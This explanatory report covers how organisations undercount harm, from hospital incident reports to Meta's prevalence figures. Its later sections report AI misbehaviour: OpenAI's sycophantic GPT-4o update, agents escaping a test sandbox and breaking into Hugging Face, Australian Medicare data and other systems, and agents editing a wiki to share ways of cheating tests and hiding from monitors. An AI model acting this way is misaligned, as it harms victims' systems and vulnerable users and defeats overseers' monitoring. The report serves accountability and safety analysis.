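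Somebody had already reported these injuries to the insurance programme, so the missing entries probably reflect employers' record-keeping more than workers' silence. In Probst's (2015) survey of 1,238 employees in 33 organisations, how supervisors enforced safety rules helped predict whether employees reported their accidents. The organisation's safety climate was a less consistent predictor.

Punishment also seems to discourage reporting. EHS Today's *Union Carpenters* describes an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in which reporting was 50 per cent less common where employers disciplined injured workers. More than 30 per cent of the apprentices said that workers rarely or almost never reported injuries.

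### Companies with busy hotlines

A high number of internal reports may be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports from staff at more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

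The two professors reported the size of the effect in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarised an earlier version with data from about 900 companies. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their systems.

| More active use went with | After one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
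| Fewer pending lawsuits | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Lower total settlements | 8.9% | 20.4% |

Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers fix problems before they reach a court. If reports simply reflected trouble, companies with more of them should have been sued more, not less. But well-run companies may both promote their hotline and give people less reason to sue. The companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and no statistical adjustment can fully capture how good a company's managers are. Employees who get a hearing inside the company may also be less likely to sue over the same harm, which would reduce lawsuits without necessarily reducing harm.

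The study also has limited bearing on physical danger, because about 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8 per cent concerned workplace safety. It is still good evidence against treating a lack of reports as success. In an article that NAVEX Global (2018) reposted, the professors said that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling its staff about the hotline.

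### Checking reports against medical records

To find out how many harms go unreported, a hospital needs a source that doesn't depend on staff reports, most obviously the patients' records. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm among the same 795 patients, who had stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004.

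To use the trigger tool, trained staff, usually nurses and pharmacists, search a patient's file for clues (triggers), such as a dose of an antidote or an abnormal blood test. When they find one, they check more closely whether care injured the patient, and a doctor makes the final decision. The second method was a computer search of the diagnostic codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and the third was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems.

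| Method | Harms found | Harms in the two most severe categories |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 18 |
| Search of discharge codes | 35 | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 22 |

Voluntary reports captured about 1 per cent of the harms and none of the eight deaths. Classen and colleagues had chosen the hospitals for their strong safety programmes, so weak reporting systems at neglected hospitals can't explain the result.

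The 1 per cent figure may be too low. The study counted any physical injury that resulted from care and needed extra monitoring or treatment, even if it was not preventable. More than half of the harms were in the mildest category, and nurses would not have thought to report many of these. The three counts also add up to exactly 393, which suggests that the researchers credited each harm to a single method, even if more than one had found it. All of the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger tool.

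Government auditors have found a higher, but still low, probability that harm is reported. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checks harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that 14 per cent of harms appeared in incident reports.

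For a newer review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), HHS OIG asked hospitals about 266 harms to patients discharged in October 2018. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the hospitals had missed 49 per cent of these harms, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 per cent. The remaining 35 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 14 per cent, because it also includes harms that hospitals found through other surveillance systems.

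Fear does not explain all of the missing reports. OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* notes that for 46 per cent of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. A clearer definition of harm might help staff report such events, but protection from retaliation would not.

### Capture-recapture

Record review also misses harms, since a doctor may never write them down. Researchers can use capture-recapture to estimate how many harms are in neither the reports nor the records. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked.

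Suppose that staff reports contain 40 harms, a record review finds 50, and 10 harms are in both. Of the 50 harms in the review, staff had reported 10, so the reporting probability is about 20 per cent. If 40 reports are 20 per cent of the total, there were about 200 harms. In general,

estimated total = harms in source A × harms in source B ÷ harms in both

200 = 40 × 50 ÷ 10

The two sources contain 80 different harms between them (40 + 50 − 10), so about 120 are in neither.

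The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 286 with 7 matches instead of 10, and 154 with 13. The Chapman estimator, a standard correction for small samples, gives 189, with a 95 per cent interval of very roughly 110 to 270.

A bigger difficulty is that the method assumes the two sources are independent, meaning that a harm which staff have reported is no more and no less likely than any other to turn up in the review. In hospitals this is often false, because a serious harm is more likely to prompt a report and also more likely to leave a trail in the notes. Suppose the hospital really had 620 harms:

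| | Actual harms | In reports | In record review | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 120 | 30 (25%) | 40 (33%) | 10 |
| Minor | 500 | 10 (2%) | 10 (2%) | 0.2 |
| All | 620 | 40 | 50 | about 10 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives about 200, less than a third of the true number. Applying it to serious harms alone gives the right answer, 120. For minor harms there will usually be no matches, so the calculation is impossible.

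Dependence between the sources can also make the estimate too high. If reviewers skip files that already have an incident report attached, the sources will overlap too little. When the analyst has good reason to think that both sources tend to capture the same harms, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that used the method, lists other conditions: both sources must define a case the same way and cover the same place and period, and the analyst must recognise every match. If clerks describe falls so differently that the analyst misses half of the ten matches, the estimate doubles to 400. A related French study, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency of Community- and Hospital-Acquired Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injuries in French Databases*, estimated that a special check of hospital patients had identified 75 per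 cent of kidney injuries caused by drugs, while the national database of voluntary reports contained only 6.1 per cent.

### Surveys and outside records

A cheaper approach is to ask people confidentially what happened to them and whether they reported it. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) anonymously surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese hospital for infectious diseases. In the previous year, the nurses had been exposed to patients' blood or other fluids 747 times, through needle injuries or splashes, and had not reported 373 of these exposures. The reporting probability was therefore about 50 per cent, so the hospital could estimate the true number by roughly doubling its official count.

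Nurses who saw the hospital's safety climate as better were less likely to have left an exposure unreported. Those who were unsure of the reporting procedure were 56 per cent more likely to have left one unreported, and those without permanent contracts were 30 per cent more likely. The survey could not establish cause and effect, but explaining the procedure to everyone would be easy to try.

Surveys can also collect workers' reasons for not reporting. Of 135 American plumbers and pipefitters who answered a survey by Moore and colleagues, 27 per cent had at some point failed to report an injury. The most common reason, which 72 per cent of this group gave, was that the injury was small. A quarter feared that contractors would not hire them again, and 14 per cent wanted a bonus for injury-free work.

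Surveys also have gaps. Only 22 per cent of the workers Moore and colleagues contacted replied, and people forget minor injuries over a year. Workers who are afraid to report to a manager may also distrust a questionnaire from the same employer, although survey designers can add random noise to the answers so that no single reply is incriminating.

Records kept outside the organisation avoid some of these problems. When 433 companies were building Denver International Airport, the injury rate based on insurance claims was twice the official rate for construction in the area, according to an earlier study that Moore and colleagues cite. Some injured workers never claim, so even the higher rate may have been too low.

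Sometimes researchers have to check patients to find out whether few reports mean few complications. *Trust but verify* examined complications of male circumcision at six clinics in Zimbabwe. Over three months in 2016, only one clinic's forms all agreed with each other, and none of them recorded any complications. When researchers compared these records with reviews of new patients, they found an average complication rate of 4.62 per cent. They estimated that the six clinics might have missed about 3,000 complications in three years.

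*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, found that underreporting is common but that estimates of its level vary with the method used. An organisation that wants to track its reporting probability over time should therefore measure it the same way each time.

### Reading a rise or a fall

A change in the number of reports means little without a second measure that doesn't depend on the same people's willingness to report. Suppose a hospital's reports rise from 400 to 600 in a year. An outside team reviews a random sample of records from each year and finds 50 harms each time. Staff had reported 10 of the first 50 (20 per cent) and 15 of the second (30 per cent), so the estimated number of harms is 2,000 in both years (400 ÷ 0.2 and 600 ÷ 0.3). The extra reports reflect staff's greater willingness to report rather than an increase in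 harm. A real review would need a larger sample, since the gap between 10 and 15 out of 50 could easily be chance.

Without such a check, people tend to choose the interpretation that suits them. Claims of sexual harassment at work rose sharply in 2017, as the #MeToo movement spread. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) suggests that the number may have risen because people became more willing to report old problems. The publicity makes that plausible, but the number of claims alone could not confirm it.

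The best second measure depends on the harm. Deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care are useful in a hospital because staff can hardly avoid recording them, and insurance claims serve the same purpose on a building site. But these measures cover only the worst harms, which may be too rare to show a change on a single ward.

If near misses and minor injuries disappear from the reports while serious injuries continue at the same rate, staff have probably stopped reporting the less serious events. A ward that files no reports deserves a visit. If wards of the same size and type average five reports a month, a ward that reports at that rate will have none in fewer than 1 month in 100.

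A low count is often a bad sign, but Campbell's law also applies when an organisation rewards managers for more reports. A manager with a quota can ask nurses to file a form for every late lunch, or to split one fall into three reports. The count then rises while the chance that somebody reports a serious error stays the same, and the people who read the forms must get through more of them to reach one that matters.

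Rewarding a high reporting probability is harder to abuse, but a manager could still inflate the estimate by choosing which records the reviewers see, or by telling staff to leave unreported harms out of the notes. Outsiders can prevent the first by drawing the sample themselves. The second is harder to stop, and they would have to interview some patients to detect it.

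## Safety figures at Meta and at AI developers

A technology company can check one measure of harm against another more easily than a hospital can, because it records nearly everything its users do and can survey thousands of them at once. In 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had two such measures for Instagram. Its published figure was that about one view in every 2,000 was of bullying or harassment. In the first results of an internal survey, more than one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had been bullied there in the past week. Both figures could be correct, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people.

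### What prevalence counts

Meta publishes a figure it calls prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Meta takes a random sample of views, and reviewers decide whether each item broke a rule. For the third quarter of 2021, the company put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05 to 0.06 per cent.

The measure doesn't rely on users to report anything, so it avoids the problem of missing reports. Unlike a count of deleted posts, it also gives more weight to a cruel post that a million people saw than to one that nobody saw.

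Reviewers count only content that breaks the rules, so they don't count, for example, party photographs that classmates post to show a girl she wasn't invited. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's safety engineering from 2009 to 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90 per cent of the problems users reported did not technically break the company's rules (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). In half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider.

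Prevalence also excludes private messages. It measures views of content such as posts and comments, so a stranger's private message asking a 14-year-old for nude pictures does not count towards it.

Prevalence is also the same whether harm is spread thinly or falls on a few people. Suppose 100,000 teenagers each look at 2,000 items a week, and 0.05 per cent of those views are of items that break the rules, which makes 100,000 views of rule-breaking items. If these views were spread at random, about 63 per cent of the teenagers would see at least one such item. If bullies aimed all of the items at 1,000 victims, each victim would see a hundred and everyone else none.

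### What young users said

Instagram's researchers ran the internal survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), in 2021. They asked roughly 238,000 users what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. Bejar was then a consultant to the Instagram team. He had returned to the company in 2019 because his daughter and her friends had repeatedly faced unwanted sexual advances online since they were 14.

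His testimony gives the first results for the youngest users:

| Experience in the previous seven days | Share of users aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Felt worse after comparing themselves with others | 39.4% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% |

The researchers later cut the figure for unwanted advances to 13 per cent. Bejar gives no revised figures for the other two, and a correction that large is a reason to treat them with caution. Even the lower figure is about one user in eight in a single week.

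On 5 October 2021 Bejar emailed these findings to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior leaders. The email also showed how little of the harm users reported to the company through its reporting buttons. In a typical week 51 per cent of users had a bad experience on Instagram. Only 1 per cent of them reported the content, and 2 per cent of those who reported it got it taken down. So out of 10,000 users, 5,100 had a bad experience, 51 reported it, and about one got something removed. Classen and colleagues found a similar rate of voluntary reporting in American hospitals.

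Poor design probably explains part of that. During Bejar's first period at Facebook, his group offered teenagers a series of questions for dealing with bullying and harassment, and 11 per cent of the 13- and 14-year-olds who started the series finished it. The group then rewrote the questions in teenagers' own words and covered a wider range of problems. Completion rose to 82 per cent, even though the new version had more steps. Bejar said that these tools were gone when he returned.

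By his account, Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied to the email with sympathy for his daughter but no concrete ideas. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg did not reply.

Meta's main objection to Bejar's comparison is that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things. The company says it acts on both, and that such surveys have led to features like the warning shown before someone posts a hurtful comment. It has also stressed that the survey recorded what users said had happened to them and did not involve reviewing the posts.

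These are fair points. A teenager may misremember when something happened, and "unwanted advances" could mean anything from a clumsy compliment to an adult asking for sex. Moderators also can't use the survey to decide which posts to remove. But even if half of the 13 per cent were mistaken or had something trivial in mind, more than 6 per cent of young teenagers would have received a serious unwanted advance within a week. And if the two measures concern different things, a low prevalence gives parents no reason to worry less about what the survey found. Bejar complained that Meta answered reports of harm with a statistic that did not cover them.

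He thought the choice of measure also mattered inside the company. Meta gives staff incentives to improve the figures it tracks and partly bases its staffing of each problem on them. A team that reduces prevalence can show its success, but a team that helps teenagers deal with strangers' messages can't unless someone keeps surveying the teenagers.

### Research that Meta did not publish

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had contrasted Meta's public and internal figures before Bejar did. In 2021 she gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the American financial regulator. According to one slide, 32 per cent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that the research was small in scale and that, on most of the other problems it covered, more of the girls who were struggling said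 Instagram helped than said it harmed them.

Haugen's documents also included an internal estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. The company had been telling the public that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found about 97 per cent before any user complained. Both figures can be true. If users post a million hateful items and Facebook removes 40,000, its software may have found 97 per cent of those (38,800) first, while 960,000 stay up. Meta replied that it was wrong to focus on removals, and that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in less than a year. Prevalence was a better measure than the 97 per cent figure, though it has the limits described above.

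In September 2025 a group of current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, described an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said that his manager ordered the recording and the notes destroyed.

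Meta called the allegations nonsense and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, since the start of 2022. That count doesn't refute the allegations, because lawyers could approve every study and still remove its worst findings. The employees' accounts don't prove them either. If the accounts are accurate, nobody can check reassuring published statistics against the research that Meta stopped or destroyed.

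Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, where Meta was accused of misleading the public about how safe its services were for children, jurors found that it had broken state consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their services had harmed her as a child. Meta said it would appeal. The New Mexico case is more relevant to safety reporting because it concerned what Meta told the public, but the verdict covered many statements, and jurors did not decide whether Meta's prevalence figures in particular were misleading.

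### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Meta's leaders had a second set of numbers. In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Its decision-makers instead had to weigh numbers against a few colleagues' feeling that something was wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update. In offline evaluations, OpenAI gave the new version fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In safety evaluations, it mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but also looked at its answers on subjects such as suicide. A small number of people then tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users. OpenAI recorded how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which version's answers they preferred,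 and how they used it. The results were generally good.

Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

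OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April because the users in the A/B test had liked it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

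The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. The update was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, who sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the update partly by whether users clicked thumbs up. A person in a manic state may be delighted to hear that quitting medication is a brave decision, and the test would record that answer as a success. Testing more users would have made the figure more precise but no better at detecting that harm.

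The decision somewhat resembles the one before the Challenger launch, when managers weighed engineers' unease against a demand for data. But the engineers at Thiokol had named a specific part and explained how it could fail, while the testers at OpenAI had only an impression. A company that cancelled every release because someone disliked its tone would release very little. Short of cancelling, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, turned those into a test, and waited a few days for the results.

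OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and give more weight to expert testers' feedback. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a launch even when the metrics looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. The promise to stop a launch on qualitative evidence is the most important of these and the hardest for outsiders to check, because the public seldom hears about stopped launches.

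### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI admitted in its account of the GPT-4o update that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it had not made this a primary focus. In October 2025 it published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health emergency. The numbers of people below are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

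| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so the figures in the last column can't be added together. As with prevalence, the share of messages is much smaller than the share of people, because even someone in crisis sends many ordinary messages in a week. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs. If ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users and the share stayed the same, the 1.2 million would become 1.5 million.

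These figures show how many people a bad answer from ChatGPT could reach, but not that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal. Government surveys suggest that more than 1 per cent of American adults make a suicide plan each year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them, whatever effect it has.

The estimates are also uncertain because, as OpenAI warned, the conversations are so rare that small differences in how it detects them can change the numbers considerably. Suppose its software catches 80 per cent of the users who are planning suicide but also flags one in 1,000 of the others by mistake. A measured share of 0.15 per cent would then correspond to a true share of about 0.06 per cent, or 500,000 people. If the software flags nobody by mistake but misses half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.3 per cent, or 2.4 million. Neither figure includes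 people who do not mention their plans to a chatbot.

In the New York Times, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the publication but objected that it gave no figures for earlier months. One month's estimate can't show whether the problem is growing or whether OpenAI's changes were helping.

OpenAI also published results from a test of its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of cases, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, the remaining 9 per cent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people a week received a bad answer. The scores are also less reliable because two clinicians grading the same answer reached the same verdict only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

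### Right once and right every time

A test score is usually an average over many questions, each of which the model answers once. Two models can both average 97 per cent even if one always fails the same three questions in every hundred and the other fails a different three each time. If both take the test ten times, the first will answer 97 of every hundred questions correctly all ten times, but the second will do so for only about 74 (100 × 0.97¹⁰).

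The first kind of model is easier to make safe because testers can find its weak points and warn people about them, whereas the second could fail on any request. If the second kind gives a suicidal user a suitable answer 97 per cent of the time, and the user comes back every night for a month, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 60 per cent, assuming each night is independent. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can exploit the same inconsistency by asking again after each refusal.

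In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

On average, these five models were unreliable on 14 per cent of the questions, several times the share their single-try scores suggest. The gap may be smaller in everyday use, since the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The exam isn't a safety test, but the same calculation would work on other kinds of questions. A developer that tests whether its model refuses dangerous requests could publish the same two figures.

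### Agents outside the monitoring

Test scores at least describe something that somebody measured. A developer's count of incidents covers only the activity that it monitors, just as a hospital's count covers only the harms that staff report:

known incidents = actual incidents × share monitored × share of those detected

If a developer monitors 60 per cent of what its models do and detects 90 per cent of the misbehaviour in that portion, it will know about 54 per cent of incidents, assuming misbehaviour is equally common in the unmonitored portion. That assumption may not hold. In July 2026 the worst known incident happened in a part of OpenAI's work where its monitors were not running.

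OpenAI deliberately weakened the safeguards of several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human help) to test their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

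The gap in monitoring may have extended beyond one set of tests. OpenAI wrote that before the incident it was monitoring many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring such runs when METR's testing began. The two accounts may concern different runs or dates. If a run was not monitored, a lack of recorded incidents is not evidence that the model behaved well.

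Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, because people at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team repaired it, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so the warning had got only partway up the company, much as the nurses' forms had at Stafford. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs, and says it has set clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

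### How the 2026 incidents became public

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to discover OpenAI's role on 20 July, and the company announced it the next day.

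In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. This was accurate about the alert, but a reader of the announcement could easily have missed that the victim had gone public three days earlier. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that it had found nothing else of the same severity or scale, apart from a small number of cases where its models had used exposed passwords to access accounts on other services.

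More incidents came out over the following two months, and outsiders found several of them.

| Target | When it happened | When OpenAI learned of it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico library and Data USA | 25–28 May | Not given | Transluce, a research nonprofit, identified them; press reports in September |
| DseWiki, a German programming site | From May, for about two months | Weeks before publication, according to Reuters' sources | Reuters, 4 September |
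| Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | The prime minister, 23 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |

The attempts on the university library and Data USA, a website of public statistics, apparently failed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* cites two people interviewed by Reuters about another case, which involved the software library RubyGems. They said OpenAI's staff realised that their agents were responsible only after a safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, traced an earlier attempt to probe Hugging Face to 13 May, according to the same article. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that event, but researchers replied that the probing seemed to go beyond what its August report described.

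#### The German wiki

The wiki case is the clearest example of a decision not to disclose. OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, which anybody can edit, to swap advice on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Four people said investigators who wanted to look more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

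OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged any investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that incident. Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute between anonymous sources and the company. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI later explained its silence by saying that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly.

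That reason may be sincere, and OpenAI was right that the industry had no agreed standard for such disclosures. But it also shows how classification, even when honest, can make safety figures misleading. English ambulance services could improve their reported response times by putting fewer calls in the most urgent class, and a developer can keep its list of security incidents short by classing an event as misalignment (behaviour that its developers did not intend).

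Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, as European law may require, but that the Commission would not say when it arrived.

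#### Australia

OpenAI had a weaker defence in the Australian case. On 18 June, an unreleased model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. The company found out in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a general address that officials checked once a day. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, the news took another week to reach the responsible minister. Nobody appears to have lost personal health records.

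Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

A developer has some reasons to wait before publishing, since its first account may be wrong and details of an unrepaired flaw could help other attackers. These are much weaker reasons for not telling the victim, who needs the information to repair the damage and can keep it private. OpenAI could have told the Australian government in August and published the details later.

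#### Critics and the new disclosure rules

In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) draw a harsher conclusion from the whole record, arguing that a company under voluntary rules will share what suits it and hide the rest. They also attack OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn, and quote the reply of its chief executive, Sam Altman, to criticism of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

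The record supports part of their case. Hugging Face, Reuters and outside researchers revealed several incidents before OpenAI did, and OpenAI chose to say nothing about the wiki. But some of the delay occurred because OpenAI didn't yet know what had happened. It learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only a week after the break-in ended, and it couldn't have disclosed the RubyGems activity before it knew about it. A duty to disclose would have sped up the report to Australia, but it would not have revealed incidents that OpenAI's monitoring had missed.

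OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident independently. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July, and Nolan reports that the investigators had just a few days in OpenAI's offices. METR called the access an excellent precedent. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside groups can't push too hard when the company decides whether they will get access again. Even an accurate review can leave the public thinking it covered more than it did. This review, for instance, did not cover the German wiki, which fell outside its dates and subject.

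On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment and six examples, such as models that hid their mistakes from users. Any employee can flag a case for review. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases understandably have no deadline, but the most serious incidents are likely to be complex, so the deadlines may apply mainly to less serious cases. OpenAI also warned that the six examples were not a full list and should not be used to judge how often its models misbehave.

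The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. Ranking the companies by how many incidents each has disclosed would be misleading. OpenAI's total is high partly because outsiders searched for traces of its agents, which often used names that pointed to the company, and partly because OpenAI has been reviewing its own records. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that this review would go back to November 2025, so OpenAI may announce more old incidents even if its newer models are behaving better.

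## Staff safety concerns at AI developers

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that 20 Democratic members of Congress sent to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026, which cites the New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from the lawmakers did not mention the warnings.

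Those two employees spoke up, but people at AI companies have some reasons to keep quiet that the nurses at Stafford did not have.

### Reasons for silence

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that can be worth many years' salary. Employees gradually earn the right to keep their equity, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested part if they leave early. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale before they can sell their shares, so it may also be able to stop someone from selling.

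When a researcher has a large financial stake in her company, even a small risk of punishment can keep her quiet. Suppose her report is worth 28 points to her before she considers punishment, the same as for the nurse who gave her own report a 30 per cent chance of working. If she would lose 200 points by being punished, she will speak up as long as she thinks the chance of punishment is below 14 per cent. If she would lose 2,000 points because most of her savings are in the company, she will speak up only if she thinks the chance is below 1.4 per cent.

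Contracts add to the risk that safety concerns are suppressed. A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to reveal the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, and it can cover opinions and publicly known facts.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher has few other places to work if one of them regards her as a leaker. Many of the outside safety groups that might hire her need cooperation from the same companies.

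Staff can also find it hard to describe a danger without revealing a trade secret. Unlike a nurse reporting a fall, a researcher who thinks a new model design is unsafe may have to explain the design, which is among the company's most valuable assets. The design may also be legal, and many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and expected to lose his equity, which he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

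In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they did not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed it.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises. Altman may well have been right that nobody had lost vested equity, but that doesn't show the threat was harmless, because employees who signed and stayed silent gave OpenAI no reason to carry it out.

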